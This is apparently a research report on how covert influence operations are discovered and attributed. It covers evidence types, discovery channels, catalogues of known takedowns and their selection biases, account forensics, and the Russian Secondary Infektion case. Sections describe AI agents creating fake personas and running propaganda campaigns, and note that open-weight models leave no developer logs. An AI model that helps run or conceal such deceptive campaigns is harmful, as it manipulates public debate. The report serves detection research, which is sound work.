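# How covert influence operations are discovered, and whether AI agents change that

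## What a covert influence operation is, and what it means to discover one

A covert influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics that hides its origin, its sponsor or the coordination behind it. Such operations are much older than the internet. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran them during the Cold War under the name "active measures", and other countries expelled hundreds of Soviet embassy staff when Moscow's role came to light (Riehle, 2024, *Ignorance, indifference, or incompetence*). Social media made these operations easier to run, because one person can operate dozens of accounts under invented names. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) reports that the three biggest platforms had announced more than 350 "takedowns" (removals of manipulative networks) since 2018.

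Outsiders know only about the operations that failed to stay hidden, so every figure on the subject is affected by selection bias. Operations are known to have been exposed when investigators matched patterns across accounts, operators made mistakes, employees talked or documents leaked. It is much less clear whether operations will still be discovered in these ways once software does the recruiting, writing and coordinating.

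Riehle distinguishes clandestine activities, which are themselves secret, from covert ones, which may be visible but whose sponsor is secret. People often confuse the two terms. An influence operation needs an audience, so thousands of people may read its posts for years without discovering the operation. Discovering it means learning that the posts are not what they seem.

### What counts and what does not

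In an invented example, the government of Arland wants voters in neighbouring Belmark to reject a gas pipeline in a referendum. If Arland's state broadcaster attacks the pipeline every night, that is open propaganda, however slanted. If Arland buys billboards with its name on them, that is ordinary advertising. A Belmark fisherman who posts, wrongly, that the pipeline will poison the cod has only spread a falsehood. Arland begins a covert influence operation when it pays people to pose as Belmark fishermen and oppose the pipeline.

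*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) draws the line in much the same place for its database of state-run campaigns. To be included, a foreign effort had to be a coordinated campaign by one state, aimed at specific aspects of politics in another, with content that looked as if it came from the target country. The database leaves out the hostile stories that Russian state-funded media ran in 2016 about NATO's operation in Estonia, because they were not presented as Estonian. Under this definition, the deception is about where the content comes from, and the content itself may be true. The database covers only campaigns by states and ruling parties, so it would exclude a gas company that hired the same fake fishermen, though the company would also be running an influence operation in the sense used here.

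Posting only true content doesn't protect an operation under platform rules either. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies its rules regardless of content or ideology. It uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for groups of accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for sophisticated cases in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier wording also required that they "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Without that condition, the term no longer means quite the same as a political influence operation, and takedown counts from different years may not measure the same thing.

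A covert campaign can promote a respectable argument. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned a group of accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments and images saying that data centres push up household electricity bills. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes this as an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate.

The definition also depends on motive. During the 2016 US election, entrepreneurs in Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, ran Facebook groups and websites about American politics to earn advertising money. Their work falls outside the definition because swaying voters was at most a by-product. The definition does cover a marketing firm working for a political client, because the client is paying it to influence people.

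These distinctions matter because mistakes affect real people. Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022) warn in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* that a wrong label can lead to the censorship of authentic speech, and that a wrong accusation against a foreign state can lead to sanctions on mistaken grounds. Genuine and false activity often mix. In 2018, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to inspire a demonstration, after hundreds of sincere people had signed up to attend.

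### The jobs inside an operation

An operation's sponsor is the government, party, company or client for whom it runs, in this case Arland's energy ministry. The ministry signs a contract with a public relations agency and may have no further part in running the campaign. A planner at the agency chooses fishing as a topic because the coastal districts are undecided, and sends the ministry a monthly report. A recruiter advertises for staff at a "regional news start-up" and hires four freelancers in Belmark. Writers produce content for the start-up's website, *Shoreline*, and draft short posts. Account operators run eighty inauthentic accounts, meaning accounts that misrepresent who controls them. A technician registers the website and keeps the software running. "Operator" without a qualifier means anyone who runs accounts, sites or software from day to day, including the technician.

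One person may do several of these jobs, but each job still leaves its own trace: a contract at the ministry, a report at the agency, a job advertisement on a public board, or a registration record for the website. Each job may also add a person who could reveal the operation.

That person can reveal only what he or she knows, and the freelancers in Belmark believe that they work for a start-up. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a similar real case, a "Social Research Center" in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a fabricated identity. The centre hired local researchers who, on OpenAI's evidence, "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". Much of what it published seems to have been their own honest work. Such people cannot confess to an operation they don't know about,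 but a reporter can still find them and ask who pays them.

This division of labour is mostly invisible from outside. Martin and colleagues did not try to separate those who order a campaign from those who carry it out, because the available information rarely allows it.

### Noticing, publishing, attributing

In March, the moderator of a Belmark fishing forum notices six newcomers using the same odd phrase about cod. She finds this suspicious, but nobody else knows about it. In May, a newspaper prints her screenshots. The operation is now public, but nobody can say who runs it, and half the readers blame a rival energy company. In September, prosecutors trace a payment to the agency and find its contract with the ministry. Only this last step is attribution, which means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who is behind an operation.

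The steps in discovering an operation can happen in different orders. Pamment and Smith describe a typical platform case in which the company receives a tip, links the accounts through its own technical data, and briefs a friendly research team. Only then does it announce the removal, and the team publishes its report immediately afterward. In their intelligence case, an agency first identifies the people behind a campaign, and government analysts then work out how much of it they can show the public, which is sometimes nothing. The date of a press release is therefore a poor guide to when anyone first knew about the operation.

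Noticing fake activity does not guarantee that platforms will act on it, either. Researchers at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and reported them to the platforms. A month later, 80% of the accounts were still active.

Readers can also assume that a published report makes its own attribution when it doesn't. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 investigative reports from 24 organisations. Nineteen made their own attribution, 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four made none. Several reports that blame the same government may therefore all rest on one platform's unpublished data.

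### The evidence behind an attribution

The framework Pamment and Smith built for the NATO centre and its European counterpart on hybrid threats sorts evidence by kind and by who holds it. Technical evidence consists of the digital traces an operation leaves. Behavioural evidence covers how its accounts act, and contextual evidence covers what they argue, when, and who benefits.

| Evidence | Open sources | Held by platforms and other companies | Classified |
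|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Data from the platform's own systems | Signals intelligence; company data under warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting, sharing and following | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus intercepts and human sources |
| Contextual | Narratives, language, political setting, who benefits | The same, plus links to earlier takedowns | The same, plus secret political assessments |

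A legal and ethical assessment runs alongside: whether blame is proportionate, whom it endangers, what it might provoke.

In the Belmark case, the registration record of *Shoreline* is technical evidence. The fact that eighty accounts share each article within minutes is behavioural evidence, and the similarity between their arguments and the minister's speeches is contextual evidence. The contextual evidence is the weakest of the three, because other people would also gain if the pipeline failed, and an adversary can design a campaign to look like someone else's.

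Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, applied the framework to real cases. One was a website behind a fabricated story that Ukraine had forcibly deported children to Spain. Its registrant was listed only as a "Private Person", its server hosted some 1,700 other sites, and it used free security certificates that require no proof of identity. The researchers concede that harmless sites share all of these features. The evidence was stronger because the site was publicly associated with a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg.

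Their behavioural example is stronger. Seventeen Kremlin-linked outlets ran a false story, supposedly from a commentator's Telegram channel, about a clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers. The news agency TASS had published the story before the channel did.

An attribution can be well supported but imprecise. Smith and colleagues distinguish between findings that the actors are based in a certain country, that they are associated with a certain organisation, that the organisation acts for a government, and that named individuals did the work under its authority. They also adapt a scale of state responsibility from cyber security, which runs from governments that ignore an operation on their soil, through those that encourage, shape or coordinate it, to those that order it or use their own staff. The contract would put Arland at "ordered". If investigators had only photographs of ministry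 officials at the agency's parties, they could argue for "shaped" at most. The wording matters in cases like the Internet Research Agency, which the Russian government did not own but which probably acted on its behalf.

Companies and governments hold the best technical evidence but seldom publish it. Financial records can link a campaign to its controller more directly than almost any other evidence, but outsiders can rarely get them.

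### Discovery channels and the coding rule

A discovery channel is the route by which an operation came to light. Seven of them cover the cases in the sections that follow.

| Channel | Meaning | In Belmark |
|---|---|---|
| Account forensics | Inference of common control from patterns across accounts, sites and infrastructure | Eighty accounts share each article within minutes |
| Operational mistake | An avoidable error by an operator that by itself points to the operation or its sponsor | An operator posts the planner's instructions together with the text |
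| Insider disclosure | Information from someone who worked for the operation, its sponsor or the platform it used | A freelancer takes her doubts to a newspaper |
| Undercover reporting | A journalist gets in by posing as a recruit or client | A reporter answers the job advertisement |
| Leaked papers | Internal documents reach outsiders without their owner's consent | The agency's invoices appear online |
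| Government investigation | Police, prosecutors, intelligence services or legislators uncover it | Prosecutors follow a payment |
| AI company records | A developer sees in its own logs what users asked its model to do | Someone requests eighty fishermen's life stories |

Each case has two codes, one for the first signal (the fact that made anyone suspect an operation) and one for the evidence that settled who ran it. The Belmark case is coded "account forensics" for the moderator's odd phrase and "government investigation" for the contract. A single code would misleadingly credit only one of these methods.

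A tip gets the code for what the informant saw. Documents count as insider disclosure if a known employee handed them over, and as a leak if their source is a hacker or unknown. If nobody has revealed the first signal, the code is "undisclosed". This code is bound to be common because platforms publish so little. If nobody has established who ran the operation, the second code is "unsettled".

Evidence counts as a mistake if it would point to the operator by itself, and as forensics if it is only meaningful alongside other evidence. The Internet Research Agency paid for divisive American Facebook advertisements in roubles, which points to Russia by itself, so it is a mistake. The same advertisements contained bad English grammar. Plenty of honest people write ungrammatical English, so the errors are meaningful only when they recur across accounts that share other features. The coding rule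 therefore classes them as forensics, although Riehle classes both the roubles and the grammar as incompetence.

Riehle also describes sponsors who don't care whether they are exposed, or who even want to be identified as a way of sending a signal. A clue that a sponsor left on purpose is not a mistake. But outsiders can seldom tell what a sponsor intended, so a clue counts as a mistake unless there is evidence of indifference. This rule probably overstates somewhat how careless sponsors are.

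### From AI-assisted writing to an agent-run campaign

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out many-step tasks with little human direction. Most AI agents are not fully autonomous, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, and someone still sets the goal.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) arranges the use of AI in influence operations as a ladder. The lowest rung is AI-assisted content production, where *Shoreline*'s writers ask a model to draft, translate and vary their posts. Planners can use AI too, and DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have had Anthropic's model Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns. According to *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026), many campaigns now have AI produce material in bulk while people select,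 edit and post it.

The next level up is coordinated synthetic personas. Software now keeps each of the eighty fishermen's characters steady and distinct, but people still direct them. The level above that is adaptive multi-agent campaigning, in which agents watch which posts catch on, change messages or targets, and divide the work among accounts with less supervision. At the top level, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals, for example by switching from cod to house prices because house prices move more voters. Schroeder and colleagues treat this last level as speculative and expect mixed human and AI operations to be the nearer concern. One example is "cyborg propaganda", which *IO Factory* (2026) defines as human accounts delivering AI content that a central team has shaped.

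The ladder measures how far a system adapts, but for discovery it matters more which jobs people still do. The term agent-run campaign therefore means an operation in which AI agents, not people, create the accounts, write the posts and coordinate them. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in the New York Times, reported that hundreds of agents working for Iran, China and groups in Israel had opened networks of fake accounts and filled them with false posts. Its sources, US officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude.

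Schroeder and colleagues, writing a few weeks later, still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale. The two findings are compatible because agents can do every routine job in a campaign without adapting much or revising any goal.

The campaigns described in the New York Times ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, so the developer has no record of their use. If Arland's agency worked this way, it would need a planner and a technician. It would not advertise jobs in Belmark, and no AI company would have a log of the eighty life stories.

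## What the catalogues of known operations show, and what they leave out

An agent-run campaign would place no job advertisements. Whether that matters depends on how often such traces gave operations away in the past. Researchers have compiled several catalogues of known operations, but most can't answer this question because they were designed to record who targets whom and by what methods. The main exception is *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah, 2020), from the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which sorts 78 Facebook takedowns by how the company said each one began.

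### The Princeton dataset

The Princeton dataset of state-run campaigns has grown over three editions. *Recent Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Nedashkovskaya, 2019) listed 53 foreign efforts. The 2020 edition, by Martin and colleagues, lists 76 foreign efforts and adds 20 domestic ones, in which a government passes off its own content as the work of ordinary citizens. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023), which accompanies the latest edition, extends the data to early 2021 and raises the totals to 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts, targeting 51 countries.

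Each entry is a combination of an attacking country, a target and a political goal. Russia's attempt to polarise American politics is one entry, and its attempt to discredit conservative critics of Donald Trump is another. Russia has 13 entries against the United States alone. The compilers chose this unit because an organisation running several campaigns must divide its effort between goals, and they wanted to see how. As a result, a sponsor with many goals has many entries.

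The compilers worked from published reports. For the 2020 edition they read 923 news stories, starting with 13 large English-language outlets such as Reuters and the New York Times, and then went through specialist sites and the work of research groups at Oxford and New York University. By the 2023 article they had used more than 1,000 media reports and 500 research reports. Each operation needs at least three sources to be included, which excludes rumours but also any operation that a platform described in one paragraph and nobody followed up.

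Russia ran 64% of the foreign efforts in the 2020 edition, down from 72% a year earlier. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accounted for most of the rest. Of all the foreign efforts, 26% targeted the United States, 9% targeted Britain and 16% targeted several countries at once. Eighteen governments ran the 20 domestic efforts. Private companies took part in 45% of the foreign efforts, media organisations in 42%, government bodies in 22% and intelligence or military agencies in 20%, and some efforts involved more than one of these. In about a quarter of the foreign efforts, press coverage was too thin to show what kind of organisation was responsible.

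The domestic data has no such gap, since every effort in it has at least one known actor. This follows from the definition and isn't a finding about domestic campaigns. The compilers count a domestic campaign only if they can attribute it to the ruling party, which excludes any with an unknown sponsor.

The 2019 edition gives an average duration of 2.2 years for foreign efforts. The 2020 edition gives an average of 2.7 years and a median of 2 for foreign efforts, and an average of 4.5 years for domestic ones. The codebook counts duration from the earliest known year of activity to the latest, so these figures don't show how long operations run before they are discovered. Some operations continue after exposure, and the averages exclude those that nobody has found, however long they have been running.

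The codebook has fields for dates, attackers, types of actor, strategies, platforms, tactics and topics, but none for how an effort came to light. Each entry links to its sources, so a reader could code the discovery channel by hand. The result would still depend on how much journalists and platforms had chosen to publish about the discovery.

### How Facebook's announcements shaped the data

The dataset's growth between 2019 and 2020 helps show where its entries come from. Martin and colleagues added 23 foreign efforts, of which only three had started in 2019. The other 20 were older cases that the earlier edition had missed. Two announcements by Facebook, as Meta was then called, led to about half of the 23. On 1 August 2019 the company announced that it had removed accounts from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the researchers identified seven efforts from that announcement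 and related reporting. On 30 October it removed Russian accounts, which revealed efforts in the Central African Republic, Libya, Madagascar, Mozambique and Sudan.

Nearly half of the efforts added to the dataset in 2020 targeted African countries or regional groups that included North Africa, while the earlier edition had a single African case. Most of the newly listed African operations had been running before 2019, but the dataset could not include them until Facebook disclosed them. Russian interest in Africa may well have grown in those years too.

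The same delay makes a drop in the most recent year weak evidence of a real decline. Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt (2020), in *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*, noted that Russia was the only country to start new foreign efforts in 2019, and it started three, compared with eight in 2018. They took this as a sign that something was holding governments back. Perhaps it was, but investigators have had the least time to examine the latest year in any edition, and the 20 late additions show how many efforts a year's delay can leave out.

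Twitter appears in 86% of the foreign efforts and Facebook in 70%, but Martin and colleagues warn that this pattern may partly reflect how much data the two companies released. Platforms that release nothing are hard to study. *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro, 2019) lists observing private services such as Signal and WhatsApp among the remaining hard challenges. The 2020 codebook has no separate field for Telegram or TikTok, both of which recur in Meta's recent case studies.

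### Other catalogues, and why they disagree

Several other catalogues draw on much the same material. Disinfodex, which began at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, collects major platforms' disclosures and the accompanying reports by independent investigators. Interference 2020, a tracker by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, covers foreign interference in the 2020 American election, as governments, journalists and platforms reported it. Fulde-Hardy's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) Activities Targeting Elections (2014-2024)* describes both and adds a newer dataset of 81 foreign campaigns against 58 elections and referendums.

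Fulde-Hardy found most of the pre-2021 campaigns in earlier datasets, including the Princeton one, and then searched public reports for later cases. An operation the Princeton team missed was less likely to reach the newer list, so agreement between the two catalogues is weak confirmation of either.

A website called the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* relies on a single source, the reports that Meta publishes about its own takedowns.

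| Catalogue | What it contains | What it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Martin and colleagues, 2020 edition | 96 state-run efforts, 2011–2019 | News and research reports, at least three for each entry |
| Disinfodex | Disinformation campaigns | Platform disclosures and accompanying investigations |
| Interference 2020 | Foreign interference in the 2020 US election | Governments, media and platforms |
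| Fulde-Hardy | 81 foreign campaigns against elections, 2014–2024 | Earlier datasets, then public reports |
| *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* | 214 operations, April 2018 to the end of 2025 | 71 reports by Meta |
| Colliver and colleagues | 78 networks, July 2018 to July 2020 | 34 reports by Facebook |

The catalogues differ widely on who runs influence operations. Russia accounts for 64% of the foreign efforts in the Princeton dataset but 36 of the 214 operations in the dashboard, or 17%. Domestic campaigns make up about a fifth of the Princeton entries, but Meta said that two-thirds of the more than 200 networks it had disrupted since 2017 targeted people in the network's own country (Peterson, 2022, *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics on websites*).

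Part of the difference comes from the rules for inclusion. Before India's 2019 election, Facebook removed accounts linked to both the governing Bharatiya Janata Party and the opposition Congress. The dashboard includes them, but the Princeton dataset excludes them because the parties operate in a democracy and could not easily use the state for political gain. The catalogues also count differently. The dashboard lists Facebook's October 2019 removal of Russian accounts in one row, with a note that it involved three networks. The Princeton dataset counts the same removal as five efforts, each for a different African country.

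News coverage probably accounts for some of the rest. A Russian campaign against an American election is covered by every outlet on the Princeton list. A network that praises a provincial governor to local voters may get two sentences from Meta and nothing from the English-language press, which would leave it without the three sources it needs for inclusion.

The dashboard's total of 214 networks is almost certainly too low, since Meta had already passed 200 three years earlier, in December 2022. The undercount is partly due to rows that combine several networks. The dashboard's advertising figures are also incomplete. The largest sum it shows for any operation is about $3.6 million, but Colliver and colleagues found one network that had spent more than $9.5 million on Facebook advertisements. The dashboard is a usable rough guide to where Meta's networks came from, but rankings by money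 spent need more caution.

Neither the dashboard nor the Princeton dataset has a column for how operations were discovered. A few of the dashboard's rows mention it incidentally. For example, the attribution column describes some Iranian actors as "FireEye-tipped", after the security firm that alerted Facebook. DISARM, an open framework for describing the methods of manipulation campaigns, has a "Found via" field in its incident records. That field is empty in *Incident I00082*, which covers Meta's report for November 2021, although Meta (2021) stated that it had found one of the networks, a Gaza network linked to Hamas, through an internal investigation.

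### What Meta says about how it found them

Colliver and colleagues read the 34 reports that Facebook published between July 2018 and July 2020 and classified the stated reasons for each investigation. Their table has 91 reasons for 78 networks because some notices gave more than one. The table below combines their eight classes into six groups. The right-hand column is a new count that applies the same groups to the 15 case studies in two reports Meta published in March and August 2026. It counts a case as Meta's own work only if Meta says it was.

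| Stated origin of the investigation | 2018–2020: 91 reasons, 78 networks | 2026 reports: 15 networks |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own teams | 59 | 4 |
| Press or other published reporting | 12 | 0 |
| Tip from researchers, civil society, journalists or security firms | 12 | 0 |
| Another technology company | 3 | 2 |
| Law enforcement | 2 | 0 |
| Not stated | 3 | 9 |

In the earlier period, outsiders prompted or helped with 29 removals, or 37% of the networks. The summary of *Hoodwinked* gives the share as "almost a third", which fits the 91 reasons better than the 78 networks. Facebook's own teams are by far the largest group, with 59 entries, but they found 25 of those networks through an ongoing investigation or through links to accounts they had already removed. The first signal in those cases may have come from an earlier case that somebody else uncovered. If a newspaper exposes Arland's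 eighty fishermen and Facebook then finds a hundred more accounts through the same phone numbers, Facebook can truthfully say it discovered the hundred itself.

The 2026 column is thin mainly because Meta doesn't say how nine of the 15 investigations began. Of the other six, Meta found four itself. It began investigating a Pakistani military network after an unnamed "industry peer" passed on information, according to the March report. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), a tip from OpenAI led to a Russian network built around a made-up think tank, the "International Burke Institute". If Meta found all nine unexplained cases itself, its own work would account for 13 of the 15 networks, or 87%. If they all came from outside, it would account for four, or 27%. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate of Meta's share.

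The August report also describes three offshoots of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation known for imitating news sites. The count excludes them because Meta treats them as part of a known campaign. Meta does not say how it found any of them, so including them would raise the number of unexplained discoveries to 12 out of 18. One of the three used a fictitious Moldovan research institute to disguise its opinion surveys, and Meta notes that GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had already drawn attention to the institute. Meta does not make clear whether GLOBSEC's report started the investigation or only contributed to it.

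This looks like a sharp fall in openness from the earlier period, when only three of 78 networks had no stated origin. Some of the fall may come from differences in coding, since Colliver and colleagues may have read vague wording more generously. The wording has certainly become rarer in the two 2026 reports. Meta also publishes less often, and its own list shows that it moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports during 2025.

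Even when Meta does give an origin, it usually says who found the network but not what they saw. Its standard phrase is "internal investigation into suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in the region". It used this wording, with small changes, for the Hamas-linked network in 2021, a Chinese network in the *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) and a Romanian one in the *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). Those investigations might have started with a cluster of shared phone numbers, an operator who logged in from the wrong country or a worried employee. Under the coding rule used here, the first signal in all of these cases is "undisclosed". Platforms are good at account forensics, but that isn't enough to classify these cases as account forensics.

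Discoveries also often have more than one source. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* (2025) attributes the discovery of a small network in Benin, which targeted mainly France, to an internal investigation that "benefited from public reporting". Colliver and colleagues could record both sources because their table allows overlaps. If a catalogue allowed only one, most coders would probably credit Meta rather than the journalists, since Meta wrote the notice.

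### How selection distorts the shares

The catalogues get most of their cases from platforms. This creates a selection effect when someone uses them to measure what share of operations platforms discover, because the way cases enter the collection depends on the thing being measured.

As a hypothetical example of how large the distortion can be, suppose that 60 operations come to light in a year. Platform staff find 20, journalists find 20, and prosecutors and leakers expose the other 20. Platforms publish notices about all 20 of their own cases. They also remove networks of accounts and publish notices in half of the journalists' cases, but in only a quarter of the cases from prosecutors and leakers, because many of those operations relied on websites, bribes or radio stations. A catalogue of platform notices would then have 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 entries. Platforms would seem to have found 57%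 of known operations (20 of 35), when they found a third (20 of 60).

If researchers knew the inclusion rates, they could correct each count by dividing it by its rate. Counts of 20, 10 and 5, with rates of 1, a half and a quarter, would each give 20. But nobody knows the real rates, and the correction does not account for operations that no one has found by any route. Researchers can only estimate the number of those indirectly.

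The catalogues can also understate how much platforms detect. Between April and September 2019 Facebook removed more than 3.2 billion fake accounts outside its takedowns of named networks, which covered only 23,608 accounts, pages and groups over two years. Most of the 3.2 billion were presumably spam, but automated systems sometimes catch parts of an influence operation before any investigator looks at it. Meta (2022) reported that its systems had caught several clusters of a network that originated in the United States this way. If they had caught the whole network, there might have been no investigation and no notice, and the operation would be missing from every catalogue.

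Selection also weakens a claim about detecting operations that use AI. In its August 2026 report, Meta says that all the networks it describes used generative AI in some form, and that behavioural detection still works because behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis identified them. This is useful evidence that AI-written content does not by itself defeat these methods, but poor evidence of how often they work, since a network that escaped them would not be in the report. One of the networks also reached Meta's investigators through OpenAI, so "identified" may there refer to mapping the accounts after someone else had supplied the first signal.

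A catalogue built from AI companies' disclosures, such as the nine cases Anthropic has published, will have the same problem, with another company's logs in place of Meta's.

### Why Western operations may be under-recorded

None of the foreign efforts in the 2020 Princeton data has a Western government as its known sponsor. The identified attackers are Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Venezuela, and seven efforts have no identified origin. The dashboard of Meta's notices lists seven operations from the United States, including one against Venezuela, Mexico and Bolivia that it attributes to CLS Strategies, an American public relations firm. But country of origin is weak evidence of who sponsored an operation, and several of the American entries are domestic political networks.

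Western governments may seldom run such operations, but the catalogues can't establish this, because several aspects of how cases are found and selected would produce the same pattern. Interference 2020 tracks foreign interference in an American election, so it could not include an American operation abroad. The Princeton compilers began with American and British news organisations, whose reporters have had good reason since 2016 to look for Russian accounts. The law enforcement agencies that Facebook credited with tips in its 2018–2020 notices were American or British, and such agencies have little reason to send a platform evidence against their own governments.

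Fulde-Hardy observes that what gets into the record also depends on investigators' access to data, their ability to understand it, and the political and economic support they can get for publishing. Colliver and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook's focus on Russia and Iran, which they call "finding what it looks for". The two countries together account for about a third of the 78 networks. Both may simply run more operations, but a company that employs Russian and Persian speakers, and that faces questions from American legislators about Russia and Iran, will also find more of them.

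In 2022 Meta reported a network that began in the United States. It had 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, focused on countries including Afghanistan, Iran, Russia and Somalia, and also ran on Twitter, YouTube, Telegram and two Russian social networks. Meta says it found the activity itself, and it put the case first in its quarterly findings. The case shows that an American platform can expose an operation from its own country, but not how many others exist that nobody has looked for.

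## Traces in accounts and websites, and the mistakes of operators

Outside researchers write much more openly than Meta about how they find operations. Nimmo's *Network analysis and attribution* describes the procedure he used at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and later at Graphika, a company that analyses social media. An outsider can discover a lot by starting from one odd post, but usually ends up needing data that only a platform holds.

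### From one account to a network

Nimmo calls the first clue the hardest to find. It often comes from a worried user and, more rarely, from a platform. For example, an employee of Vietnam Veterans of America found an impostor Facebook page that had twice as many followers as the group's real page. This discovery started an investigation into disinformation aimed at American veterans. Investigators who search on their own look for details that don't fit, such as a Twitter account that seems to be in Tennessee but has a Russian mobile number, or an "MI6 agent" whose English is almost Shakespearean.

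To get from the six Belmark newcomers with the odd phrase about cod to all eighty accounts, an investigator records everything public about the six and looks for habits that are common among them and rare among everyone else. Sharing every *Shoreline* article within minutes is a much more useful clue than posting about cod, which is common on a fishing forum. The investigator looks for other accounts that share these habits, studies those for further habits, and searches again, stopping when each new round turns up only accounts that fit the pattern badly.

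Repeated text is the easiest trace to follow, because a search engine will find exact matches. Nimmo searches for a sentence from the third or fourth paragraph of an article, since operators who copy articles often rewrite the headline and opening but leave the rest unchanged. Spelling mistakes make even better search terms. One article by a suspected Russian operation misspelled Salisbury, the English city where the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal was poisoned, as "Solsbury". Searching for that spelling gave far fewer results than the correct one, and many more of them were relevant.

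Analytics codes and registration details can also link websites to each other. Many site owners use Google Analytics to count visitors, and each page then carries the owner's code. Two sites with the same code probably have the same owner. The British researcher Lawrence Alexander used these codes to identify 19 websites run by the Internet Research Agency. In August 2018 the security firm FireEye linked apparently unrelated sites in an Iranian operation through their registration details, including email addresses. Nimmo says that more careful operations now hide their registrations behind privacy services.

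Creation dates and posting times also help investigators. Eighty accounts that joined in one week are suspicious, and so are eighty that post only during the office hours of a distant time zone. Sites differ in how much they show outsiders. Reddit shows when an account was created, to the second. Facebook doesn't show this, so investigators use the date of the first profile picture instead.

Each of these traces is weak evidence on its own. Suppose the Belmark forum has 20,000 honest members. One in 20 posts once and never returns, one in 100 uses the unusual phrase, and one in 200 shares *Shoreline* articles. Used alone, these tests would wrongly flag 1,000, 200 and 100 honest members respectively. If the three habits were independent, the expected number of honest members with all three would be 20,000 ÷ (20 × 100 × 200), or 0.05, so almost any account that matched all three would be fake.

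But the habits may not be independent. If *Shoreline* itself uses the phrase and half of its honest readers pick it up, the expected number of honest people with all three habits rises to 2.5 (100 × ½ × 1/20). Nimmo likewise says that sharing an operation's content is a weak signal, because many people innocently shared the Internet Research Agency's memes.

| Trace | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Repeated text, images and spelling mistakes | Anyone |
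| Links to the same websites | Anyone |
| Posting times | Anyone, if the site shows them |
| Account creation dates | Anyone on some sites, only the platform on others |
| Website registration and analytics codes | Anyone, unless the owner hides them |
| Phone numbers, sign-up emails and IP addresses | Usually only the platform or email provider |
| Posts the platform has removed | The platform, and anyone who saved a copy |

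Outsiders need the platforms' data to see the full extent of an operation. An outsider can show that eighty accounts behave alike, but usually only the platform can see that they all logged in from one office. In August 2022 DFRLab found six inauthentic Facebook pages that were buying advertisements about Germany's energy crisis. According to DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022), Meta reviewed those pages along with others that German media had found, and uncovered 1,633 accounts and 703 pages. They were part of the operation known as Doppelganger.

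Nimmo tries to find as much of a network as possible before publishing, since operators are likely to delete or abandon the rest once they know someone is watching. He also saves copies of what he finds, because a platform may remove the accounts before he finishes.

### Secondary Infektion, 2014 to 2020

Secondary Infektion was a Russian operation that planted forged letters, invented interviews and doctored screenshots on blogs and forums. DFRLab named it after Operation Infektion, the Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, Francois and colleagues, 2020) traced its posts back to January 2014. By early 2020 it had published at least 2,500 items in seven languages on more than 300 platforms and forums.

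The operation ran for over five years before anyone exposed it, although people noticed pieces of it. In 2016 Natalia Jaresko, then Ukraine's finance minister, came across a forged letter in her name and publicly corrected its formatting and poor English. Forum users mocked some posts as the work of Russian trolls. Reddit's automatic filters deleted others because the accounts were only minutes old. These were isolated discoveries of forgeries or spam. Exposing the operation would have required connecting a letter on one site with a post on another, which was difficult because the operators used a new account for almost every post.

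On 6 May 2019 Facebook announced that it had removed 16 accounts, four pages and one Instagram account, which had about 1,100 followers on Facebook and 80 on Instagram. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, credited the find to "ongoing internal investigations" into suspected Russian activity, but did not disclose what first drew Facebook's attention to the accounts.

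Facebook gave DFRLab the names of the accounts shortly before removing them, but none of its internal data. Aleksejeva, Andriukaitis and colleagues started from those names and found the operation on more than 30 social networks and blogging platforms (*Operation "Secondary Infektion"*, June 2019).

One of their chains led from a single Facebook account on the list to five other sites. On 2 August 2018 the account shared a meme showing a fake tweet in which the US senator Marco Rubio accused British intelligence of planning to use deepfakes to help the Democrats. The meme came from the website FunnyJunk, where an account called "ellisonredfall" had joined on 1 August, posted it and gone silent. On 3 August the same article about the fake tweet appeared on sites based in Berlin, San Francisco, Pakistan and Australia.

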